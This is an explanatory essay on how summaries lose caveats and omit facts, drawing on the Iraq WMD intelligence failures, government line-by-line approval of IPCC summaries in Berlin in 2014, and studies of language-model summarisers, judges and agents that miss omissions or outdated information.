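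This explanation resembles the laboratory finding by Graeber and colleagues that people lost caveats without meaning to. It does not account for the reference to the American homeland, which somebody had to add. Elsewhere, the estimate limited such attacks to cases in which the regime feared for its survival or wanted revenge.

### Layering

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes a further problem, which it calls layering. Analysts base a new assessment mainly on earlier assessments, with little new evidence, and do not carry forward the uncertainty of the earlier ones. Unlike participants in a transmission chain, who repeat a claim, these analysts draw a new conclusion at each stage, which adds new uncertainty to what was already there.

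The committee's clearest example is the estimate that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might hold 500 tons. The estimate rested largely on a judgement that Iraq may have moved chemical munitions between sites in spring 2002. That judgement rested largely on satellite images of a type of tanker truck that the army had once used for decontamination around chemical weapons. Such trucks can also carry water to put out fires, so keeping one at any ammunition depot is a sensible precaution.

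The committee does not put numbers on these steps, but an invented example shows how their uncertainty compounds. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that the truck indicates chemical weapons. If it does, she is 70% sure that Iraq was moving them, and if it was moving them, 70% sure that it had resumed production. The chance that all three steps hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A colleague who sees only her last step might report 70%. Iraq could have resumed production even if the truck was there for fires, but a figure above 34% would need other evidence.

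The committee accepts that analysts must reason from earlier judgements. But a reader of the estimate could not see how many earlier judgements it relied on, or that those judgements were ultimately based on evidence about a truck.

### The president's daily brief

President Bush also received short articles on current intelligence each morning in the President's Daily Brief. The WMD Commission saw only a limited selection of these articles, but found that they had many of the estimate's faults "in a magnified manner". The articles often did not mention the uncertainty behind a judgement, and some contained information from a known fabricator even though a warning about him was in circulation.

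Headlines written to catch the reader's eye left out any doubt. The format also falsely suggested that evidence was accumulating. A president who reads about the same subject several mornings in a row will tend to think the case is growing, even if every article relies on the same source. The White House refused to let the Senate committee see the briefs, so the committee could not fully establish what policymakers had been told.

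### Wrong analysis, lost caveats and political selection

The estimate would still have been wrong with better summaries. After United Nations inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. Analysts began with the hypothesis that Iraq still had such weapons. The WMD Commission considered this reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. Over time, analysts came to treat the hypothesis as a presumption. When sources denied that the weapons existed, analysts tended to dismiss them as lying or ignorant, and they tended to treat missing evidence as proof of skilful concealment.

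Many of the analysts told the Senate committee that more time would have improved their wording but not changed their main conclusions. Without the caveats, the agencies' mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was presented as fact. Restoring every caveat would not have corrected the mistake, but it would have shown a senator that this was a judgement and given her a reason to ask what it was based on.

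It is harder to establish that evidence was selected for a political purpose. A committee of senior national security officials at the White House asked for the white paper in May 2002, four months before senators requested the estimate, so the paper did not begin as a summary for Congress. In January 2003, National Security Council staff thought the nuclear part of the draft speech was weak and asked for more material. An advocate would make that request, but someone with honest doubts might make it too.

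Selection also removed errors. State Department analysts marked 38 items in a draft of Powell's speech as weak or unsupported, and 28 of them were removed or corrected in the final text. Powell dealt with weaknesses that people pointed out to him, but the claim about mobile laboratories stayed in because those who knew what was wrong with its sources did not reach him.

### Whether anyone put pressure on the analysts

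The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons, including through Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA. The WMD Commission agreed, reporting that analysts all denied changing any judgement. Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion in Britain, but thought the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence.

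Analysts' denials are good evidence that nobody gave them orders, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, which people may not notice or want to admit. One senior DIA analyst told the Senate committee that people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, though he could not name an assessment that anyone had changed as a result. Three Democratic members of the committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, argued in their additional views that the report had not fully explained the pressure on analysts, who had to reach judgements after policymakers had publicly announced their own conclusions.

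Others objected to what the inquiries had left out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Cirincione (2005) called the WMD Commission's work "half a report" and cited the commission's own account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability. They were removed after the invasion, so their removal cannot explain the estimate, but it may suggest that the agency discouraged dissent.

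The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, as it acknowledged in a sentence quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) commentary therefore concluded that nobody could tell whether the White House had put too much pressure on the agencies. According to Arms Control Today, Pentagon policy staff also bypassed the agencies by giving the White House their own briefings on Iraq's suspected links to terrorists. A former State Department official described these briefings as more alarmist than the agencies' view, but was unsure how much influence they had.

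The timing suggests that pressure was not the main cause of the mistaken analysis. The CIA reached its conclusion about the tubes in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and well before the public campaign for war. Analysts were relying on Curveball in 2000, under a different president. The main change in the autumn of 2002 was that the agencies stated their conclusions more firmly, and by then they knew which answer their readers expected.

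Paul Pillar, the official responsible for the white paper, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. The Senate committee examined this question in a second report, in 2008, over the objections of most of its Republicans. The committee found that official statements about a nuclear programme generally matched the agencies' estimates but did not convey the substantial disagreements among them. It also found that statements describing Iraq and al-Qaeda as partners went beyond the intelligence.

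### Standards for sources and confidence

In December 2004, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies, so the head of the CIA no longer spoke for all of them. A 2007 directive required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. Another directive set rules for citing sources. Agencies also began to define the words they used for probability, as climate scientists had already done for governments.

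Estimates now usually distinguish likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence for that judgement is. Under this scheme, the smallpox claim would have been an even chance, held with low confidence. The agencies had already drawn this distinction in a December 2001 chart, which put the likelihood of a smallpox weapon at 40 to 60% and rated the quality of the information as "poor".

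Confidence labels help only if the analysts' confidence is justified. The 2002 estimate expressed "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and high confidence that it possessed chemical and biological weapons, but both judgements were wrong.

A 2007 estimate on Iran shows both the value and the limits of the new rules. The estimate included a page explaining its terms and judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons programme" meant weapon design and secret enrichment work, not the enrichment that Iran carried out openly. The halt made headlines around the world, usually without the footnote. The estimate stated this limitation where hurried readers were least likely to see it.

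*Better Together* (2019), by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues, tested whether reviewers can apply the standards consistently. Fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on the 2007 directive. Individual raters agreed poorly, but averages over several raters were much more reliable. A single reviewer's certification that a report meets the standards is therefore a fairly weak assurance. The study did not test whether reports with higher scores are more often right.

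*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared about 1,500 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit with what happened. The forecasts were accurate, though slightly too cautious overall. Because the analysts had given numerical probabilities, the result shows that intelligence analysts can judge their own uncertainty well. But most of the forecasts were about events that would soon either happen or not, so the analysts could learn from the outcomes. Analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons after 1998 had no such feedback until the invasion.

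## How governments review the climate panel's summaries

In climate science, governments have a written right to edit the summaries addressed to them, whereas any influence officials had on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was informal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, assesses published research. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit emissions.

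### From chapters to summary

Authors condense the chapters of each report into a Technical Summary and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. In 2014, Working Group III, which deals with limiting emissions, condensed its report from more than 2,000 pages to 33, according to *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). Robert Stavins, an economist, had helped lead the report's chapter on international cooperation.

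Experts comment on the first draft of the chapters, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then review the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers. The current assessment cycle follows this order. Under the timetable in the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel*, governments will receive the final draft of a report on cities from 11 December 2026 and meet to approve its summary from 15 to 19 March 2027.

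Authors have to consider every comment and record what they did about it. Working Group III received more than 38,000 comments for its 2014 report. According to *IPCC Process*, the panel publishes the first two drafts, the comments and the responses with the finished report, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

Government delegates then meet the authors. They accept the chapters as a whole, which IPCC (2018) defines as agreeing, without line-by-line discussion, that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. They approve the Summary for Policymakers one sentence at a time. John Broome (2014), an author of the 2014 report, described this process in *A philosopher at the IPCC*. Each sentence appears on a screen, delegates propose amendments, and the authors consider whether the chapters support them. Once nobody objects, the chair brings down a gavel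 and the sentence turns green.

### What authors can refuse

Each sentence in a summary needs the support of the chapters and the consent of every delegation. Authors can refuse an amendment that goes beyond the evidence, but they cannot keep a sentence that one government will not accept. *UN climate report balances science and politics* (Ritter, 2014) reported that Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II, compared this to a one-way valve. Governments can remove findings but cannot add their own.

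Authors can prepare for the session by strengthening the chapters. In 2013, Working Group I wanted its summary to include the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, the relevant chapter's authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea, so they made sure in advance that each sentence had support. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected at the session, but the carbon budget stayed in and was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval.

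Statements in the summary end with the numbers of the chapter sections that support them. A reader who doubts a sentence can look up the longer discussion and the studies it cites. Such a reference might have helped the American official who did not recognise a discredited source in Powell's draft speech.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

The IPCC also defines its words for uncertainty, so that authors of different chapters use them in the same way.

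| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors use these terms when they can estimate a probability. They also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

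In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people interpret the panel's likelihood terms. They showed 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the report's authors had in mind. For one sentence containing "very likely", only about 5% of participants gave a figure above 90%, and about a quarter gave one below 70%.

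For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. People everywhere placed the probability terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. As a result, well-established findings seemed less certain to them and remote possibilities seemed more likely. Repeated retelling by a language model had a similar effect on Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts about sweeteners.

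The participants' opinions may explain part of the result. In a 2012 study, Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of the terms varied with their political ideology and views on climate change, so some participants may have reported what they believed instead of what the authors meant. The scoring was also strict, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% counted as wrong. But printing the numerical range beside the term in each sentence brought people's answers closer to the definitions in every country. The IPCC's summaries still mostly give the ranges in a footnote.

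### Berlin, April 2014

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin on 7 April 2014 to approve the Working Group III summary. The draft included charts that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China, had risen sharply in the previous decade, while those from industrialised countries had begun to level off.

A smaller group of delegates and authors argued about these categories for three days, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* recounts. The authors defended income as the most important single determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. They also offered to take the word "income" out of that part of the summary, apart from a footnote on method, while keeping four similar groups. Several countries still refused. On Friday evening, the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer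 told the full session that there was no consensus, and delegates agreed to delete:

- a figure showing carbon dioxide emissions by region
- three charts of emissions by income group, one of which compared emissions where fuel was burned with emissions where the resulting goods were consumed
- half a paragraph on the growth of emissions by sector, and two paragraphs on regional and income patterns and emissions per person
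- references to two chapter sections that used income groups, 1.3 and 5.3

The last deletion did a different kind of harm because it removed the references, which show readers where to find the material a summary has to leave out. Without them, someone reading this part of the summary could not tell that the chapters compared emissions by income. The Netherlands proposed a footnote, which the rules allowed, to record its objection and list the missing figures, but according to Broome the proposal failed, sometime after four in the morning.

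Broome describes the objectors as a coalition led by Saudi Arabia. David Victor, another author, also named Brazil, China and Malaysia in National Geographic (2014). The official session report, IPCC (2014), lists formal reservations from 13 delegations, including Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Egypt and Venezuela, but not Brazil or China. Several of these statements have almost identical wording, so they are weak evidence that each delegation examined the method independently.

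### Two ways to group the same countries

The objectors had a serious argument about method. If analysts sort countries by current income, the countries that have grown fastest will have moved into richer groups, and their emissions will be counted there.

Choosing which year's income to group countries by is a form of reframing, because two accurate charts of the same emissions can show different trends. In a hypothetical example, two equally poor countries each emit 100 units in 1990. By 2010, one has industrialised, reached middle income and tripled its emissions to 300, while the other still emits 100. A chart that groups them by 2010 income shows emissions rising by 200% in the middle-income group and not at all in the low-income group. A chart that groups them by 1990 income shows emissions rising by 100% in a single poor group.

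Neither chart covers the period before 1990, which was the main political concern. Developing countries said that linking emissions to income growth would distract from the historical responsibility of countries that industrialised earlier, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Common Dreams (2014).

These are good reasons to add a second chart or a warning about the categories, but much weaker reasons to delete every chart. They are even weaker reasons to delete the references, which led to a full account of the method. The regional figure was also deleted, even though some objectors had suggested grouping countries by region instead. Bolivia conceded in its reservation that income groups could be appropriate for scientific results, but not for making policy.

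### Other changes in Berlin

The chapter Stavins had helped lead fared even worse in the summary. At about 11 p.m. on Friday, the co-chairs gave a group of delegates and authors two hours to agree on a text about international cooperation. Stavins reports that the group removed almost 75% of it, including nearly all the examples. He did not blame any particular country. Many of the delegates also negotiated climate treaties for their governments, so they had to approve an assessment of their own agreements.

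A rule that lets any government block a sentence can remove many sentences even if each government rarely objects. If each of the 107 delegations independently had a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, only 34% of sentences would remain. The actual share was much higher because countries with similar interests object to the same sentences and most objections lead to new wording. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records many such compromises.

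| Draft | Approved text | Who asked for a change |
|---|---|---|
| "More than half" of carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | "About half", without the tonnages | China |
| Fossil fuels caused 80% of emissions growth in 2000–2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 | Saudi Arabia and others |
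| Ending fossil fuel subsidies could cut emissions significantly, at a net gain to society | It could cut emissions | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Venezuela |
| Large-scale bioenergy raises "risks and concerns" | It raises concerns | Brazil |
| Uncertainty about the climate's response means higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" | Deleted | China |
| Scenarios cover a range of technologies and institutions | The same, with a warning that models have limitations | Bolivia and Saudi Arabia |

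Approval added a caveat about the models to the summary and removed one about higher temperatures, although the approved text still gives a wider temperature range that allows for that uncertainty. Some changes only made a statement less specific. For example, "about half" replaced 1,100 out of 2,000, but readers could still work out the tonnages from the sentences that followed.

Governments also protected findings. Several developing countries wanted to remove the statement that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C involve cutting emissions by 40 to 70% by 2050. Developed countries defended it, and it stayed. Saint Lucia and Norway persuaded the authors, who had removed median temperature figures, to restore them.

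The session report mentions changes to the underlying report to make it consistent with the approved summary, so Stavins and Broome slightly overstate when they insist that the session left the chapters and the Technical Summary untouched. British officials made a similar change when they removed the "may" from the body of the Iraq dossier. In Berlin, however, the panel listed the changes in a separate document, and the income groups stayed in the chapters. The objectors' reservations list the sections and figures where readers can find those groups.

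### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

The Berlin session, which several authors found infuriating, may not be typical. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts and final versions of several summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by at least 17%. The exceptions occurred when delegates could not agree on a politically sensitive subject, as in Berlin.

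They also followed one summary through every round of revision. Most changes came before the final session, when authors were responding to written comments, and made the text clearer and more rigorous. At the final session, delegates were more concerned with whether the text was relevant to policy and whether the examples were comprehensive. That helps explain the extra length, since adding an example is an easy way to satisfy a country that feels left out.

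Summaries scored about as well on standard readability formulas as other professionally edited assessments, and approval made some easier to read and others harder. A lead author who co-wrote *Defogging Climate Change Communication* suspects that repeated rounds of criticism lead people to avoid clear statements. The formulas cannot show whether this is true because they mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so a vague sentence such as "It could cut emissions" scores better than a longer one that gives the amount.

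It is harder to establish whether approval makes the panel overcautious. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in the panel's 2013 report on the physical science and called its tone remarkably conservative. But the panel's scientists choose most of those terms before the approval session, so the count cannot show what governments changed.

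Length and readability also don't show whether the missing material mattered. A summary could grow by a fifth and still lose its most important chart. Field, one of Mach's co-authors, had also run approval sessions, and he called the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Other researchers might have chosen to measure something else, though Field's role and his view of the process are no reason to doubt the word counts.

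### Whether governments should keep the power to approve

*IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) summarises three articles in *Science* from July 2014 that debated what had happened in Berlin. Victor and two co-authors argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. Victor saw no way to fix this in a body that requires consensus, and advised the public to look to national assessments on politically difficult subjects.

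Edenhofer replied that the authors' presence had kept the summary consistent with the chapters and therefore scientifically credible. This defends the surviving sentences well but does not address Victor's complaint about the missing ones. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer said the real difficulty is that facts and values are entangled in any assessment of policy.

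Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha wanted governments to keep approving the summary. According to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that shielding it from governments would make it less relevant to policy, and that government ownership is what distinguishes it from other technical reports. They favoured more and earlier discussion between scientists and governments, which could have exposed the dispute over income groups before the final night.

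The benefit of ownership is hard to measure, and much of the testimony for it comes from people who ran the process. The reservations from Berlin provide some indirect evidence. Several delegations declared that they would not consider themselves "bound" to the use of income groups, which suggests they thought that accepting a report committed them to something. A government that has approved a sentence about the causes of emissions will also find it awkward to call that sentence propaganda during treaty talks.

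Kari De Pryck, who studies the panel, warns in *Governmental Approval* that governments can sometimes make reports irrelevant to policy as they take ownership of them. Governments' incentives have not changed since Berlin. *The Politics of Approval* (2024) describes the approval session as governments' last chance to shape the text, and they may receive the final version only a day or even an hour beforehand. When delegates approved the summary of the latest Synthesis Report in 2023, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

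Authors also have some leverage. During the Berlin negotiations, one delegate privately threatened to have the whole ethics section deleted. Broome and his colleagues pointed out that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could say what they liked to the press, which seemed to calm the delegates. Broome thinks a joint threat to withdraw their names might also have saved the country figures, but nobody was organised enough to make one at half past four in the morning.

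Stavins urged the panel to direct public attention to the Technical Summary and the chapters, which governments can comment on but do not edit line by line. Victor and his co-authors did this in *Science*, publishing a chart of emissions by income group adapted from the Technical Summary less than three months after delegates had deleted such charts. But they had been involved in the report and knew what was missing. A legislator with only the 33-page summary would not have known, and might also have missed some of what it did include. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) found that neither group appreciated how soon emissions had to peak, although the panel had included this finding in its 2022 summary.

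## Whether readers and models notice what a summary leaves out

A reviewer may have both a summary and its source, unlike the legislator with only the climate summary, but she may still check them in a way that cannot reveal an omission.

Reviewers usually check a summary by looking in the source for support for each sentence. This catches false sentences but misses omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence to check. If a report makes 2,000 statements and its summary makes 20, checking the summary takes 20 look-ups. To find the important omissions, the reviewer has to go through all 2,000 statements, identify the 1,980 or so that are missing, and judge whether each one matters to the decision.

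### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in these drafts. Because nobody can reread every transcript, companies use a second language model, called a judge, to compare the transcript with the note and flag problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can detect omissions.

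They needed notes with a known omission. Doctors' notes were unsuitable because all 98 that they examined from two public collections had material differences from the transcript, averaging between 7 and 11 per note. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained them, and then removed one. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed inspection. The main test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean ones.

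Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the clean version of the same note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79 to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. One judge, instructed only to check that the transcript supported the note, had a rate of exactly 50% on omissions.

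In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. On that task, the best of the eight designs that scored notes out of ten flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Another design flagged 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the clean ones, so a doctor would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and having a program rewrite it all failed to produce a usable detector. One judge, which the team uses in its commercial evaluations, had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt, but deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes.

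Judges probably miss omissions because they look for a passage to cite, and an omission does not provide one. Fox and colleagues point to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions and much worse at finding deletions, but improved when the researchers put a marker in each gap. Reviewers can't use this remedy, because they would have to find an omission before they could mark it.

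People may not share this imbalance. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different and the doctors did not have the source, so the comparison is only suggestive. The doctors also missed most errors of both kinds, so the study gives no reason to rely on human readers. Ghafouri and Ferrara's readers sensed that the shortened library article was incomplete, but this is easier than identifying the missing fact.

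### Listing the facts before checking the note

Fox and colleagues detected omissions better when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. In their pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript, usually about 39, without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate items and grades how important each remaining fact is. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

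They also found, by accident, a version that needs only one call. The prompt-rewriting program had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. It performed poorly at first because the judge had no room to write out its reasoning. Once the judge had that room, it detected more omissions than any other method they tested at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
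|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written prompt, no reasoning | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 | A score and comments |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| List and check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

Giving the judge the list but still asking for one overall score closed about a third of the gap between an ordinary judge and a simpler version of the pipeline. Requiring a separate verdict on every fact closed the rest.

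Averaging those verdicts lost most of their benefit. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average, so clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In one set of notes, a cut-off based on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms. The component with a 1.2% failure rate passed for a similar reason.

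Even the best of these methods misses most important omissions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have one. At the rates in the table, the single call would flag about 111 of them along with 43 clean notes, so most flags would be worth a doctor's time. But 189 of the 846 unflagged notes, or 22%, would still have an important omission, compared with 30% of all notes before the check.

The rates also changed when Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 real notes from commercial products. The single call flagged 85% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44% of those that an earlier review had cleared. A stricter cut-off lowered these figures to 32% and 5%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed, so the true error rate is uncertain. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it usually named the fact that the review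 had found missing (34 of 45 notes).

Both methods nearly always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the pipeline caught none and the single call caught four. A doctor who checks only the allergy list will miss a penicillin allergy mentioned only in the treatment plan, though one who reads the whole note may find it. The pipeline was also poor at detecting false statements, so its users also need an ordinary sentence-by-sentence check.

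The pipeline's results could be inflated because it resembles the procedure that created the test notes, which also began with a list of facts. A cruder system with different prompts ranked flawed notes below clean ones about as well as the simpler pipeline, which weakens this concern. But that system also listed facts, and nobody outside the team has labelled these omissions.

Even with the same list of facts, people and models can disagree about which ones matter. Two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance until Fox and colleagues gave them a written scale. A doctor on the team graded ten facts that had triggered flags. All ten were medically relevant, but the doctor called only one critical at first and six after a second look. A buyer in a cold country and one in a warm country would also struggle to agree on a list for the component test.

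### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also omit part of a sentence. A medical paper might report that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults over six weeks. If the summary reads "the drug reduces pain", a reviewer will find support for that claim in the paper and may not notice that it is no longer limited to those adults or to six weeks.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for overgeneralisation. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if, unlike the original, it left out the limits on who a finding applied to, stated a result in the present tense instead of the past, or turned a result into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high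 for models as for expert writers summarising the same medical articles.

Models told to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. In contrast, Zeng found that an instruction to be exact preserved facts, but Zeng checked names, deadlines and budgets, which a model can copy. The scope of a medical finding may be spread over several sentences, none of which looks like a fact to preserve.

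The figures measure changes in scope, and a broader claim is not always false. A drug that works in 60 adults may well work in others. The rates also do not describe all models, since those tested date from early 2025 or before and Anthropic's Claude models did much better than most. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, which is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away.

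Summaries can also leave out whether anyone has checked a claim. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that models reviewing requests approve more of them when a handoff, the text one AI agent writes for the next, has lost the note that a claim is unverified.

### When the summary is out of date

A summary that was accurate when written can omit what has happened since. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model called Jev handles such summaries. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability in about a fifth of a second, without writing out any reasoning. Developers use it for quick decisions inside larger AI systems.

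The researchers gave Jev an invented log in which people joined and left projects, and asked which projects one person now belonged to. They sometimes added a one-line summary of that person's position. When the summary was correct, Jev always answered correctly. When the summary left out the latest change, Jev chose the out-of-date answer in 61 to 100% of the items that offered it. The rate varied with the number of changes and was higher when the log was long.

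Jev had the complete log every time, but it still did worse with an out-of-date summary than with no summary. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, it correctly answered 84% of the questions involving several changes without a summary and 58% with an out-of-date one.

Jev did not do much better when Yang and colleagues asked it directly whether a summary was correct. It accepted 91% of the correct summaries but rejected only 62% of the outdated ones. For the longest logs, Jev rejected almost none of the summaries that omitted one of only two changes.

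Passing Jev's less confident answers to a stronger model works for catching mistakes Jev makes by itself, but not for catching those caused by an outdated summary. If one picks a wrong and a right answer at random, the wrong one has the lower confidence 83% of the time when the mistake is Jev's own. When an outdated summary caused the mistake, the figure is 53%, barely better than chance. When the person's history contained just two changes, Jev was usually more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it did not.

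A model that writes out its reasoning is much better at noticing outdated summaries. Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of them when asked to check, and answered 83% of the questions correctly when an outdated summary accompanied the log. The gap suggests that asking for the check explicitly helps. The logs were small and synthetic, and each tracked only one person's status, so the percentages will not carry over to real files. But outdated summaries are harder to notice in real files. For instance, the Iraq estimate still relied on the Iraqi major months after the notice about his fabrications.

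### Agents that summarise their own work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It accumulates a history of what it has done and seen, and agents now routinely have to shorten this history when it becomes too long or too expensive to process. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites data from 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which the median shortening removed 73% of the history.

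One study compared ways of shortening an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs with three models. Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software faults. On these tasks, having a Qwen model summarise the whole history lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. Replacing the output of old commands, such as the contents of files the agent had opened, with short placeholders hardly changed the success rate. Both methods cut the text the model processed to slightly less than 60% of the original amount.

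So the damage depended on what the agent lost as well as how much. The placeholders may have helped, as the markers did in AbsenceBench. An agent that sees "output cleared" can reopen the file, but a fluent summary gives it no sign that the file contained anything else. Satish and colleagues did not test this explanation. Shortening did more harm on a set of command-line tasks, where 11 of the 12 methods lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points.

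Results also varied between models using the same method. By default, each model worked from summaries it had written itself, so a model that did badly may have written poor summaries or used good ones poorly.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a change that an overall success rate would hide. Their agents searched the web for answers to difficult questions, up to a fixed number of steps. Whenever an agent's retained history reached twelve rounds, the researchers cleared some or all of it and left the agent with one of four amounts of information.

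| What the agent kept | Answered before the limit | Accuracy of those answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 56.0% | 25.0 |
| A summary | 63.7% | 37.4% | 27.7 |
| The last six rounds | 30.9% | 61.0% | 29.3 |
| A summary and the last six rounds | 30.8% | 63.3% | 28.1 |

The summary did not lower the overall score. But agents with only a summary gave an early wrong answer to about 40% of the questions, compared with 13% for agents that kept nothing. Someone who acts on an agent's answer may prefer an agent that runs out of time to one that gives a wrong answer.

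Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. A simpler explanation also fits the figures. Agents that answer twice as many questions early will attempt harder ones, so their accuracy will fall even if the summaries contain no errors. Either way, keeping six rounds of the original history alongside the summary removed the problem. The summary then added little, since agents given only the six rounds did about as well.

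### Summaries written from summaries

The idea of having a model summarise its own summaries became prominent with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. Models at the time could not process a whole book at once, so the researchers divided each book into passages, had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one, joined the results, and repeated the process until one summary remained. One advantage was that a person could judge any single step without reading the book. In a test on 40 new books, people who had read them rated about 5% of the summaries as highly as ones written by humans.

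Summarising a text one part at a time made each step easy to check, but it also made omissions hard to find. In a detective story, muddy boots in chapter two may look unimportant until the last chapter. A model summarising chapter two may leave them out, and a person checking that summary has no reason to object. At the final step, the model and the checker see only the earlier summaries, so neither can tell that the boots are missing.

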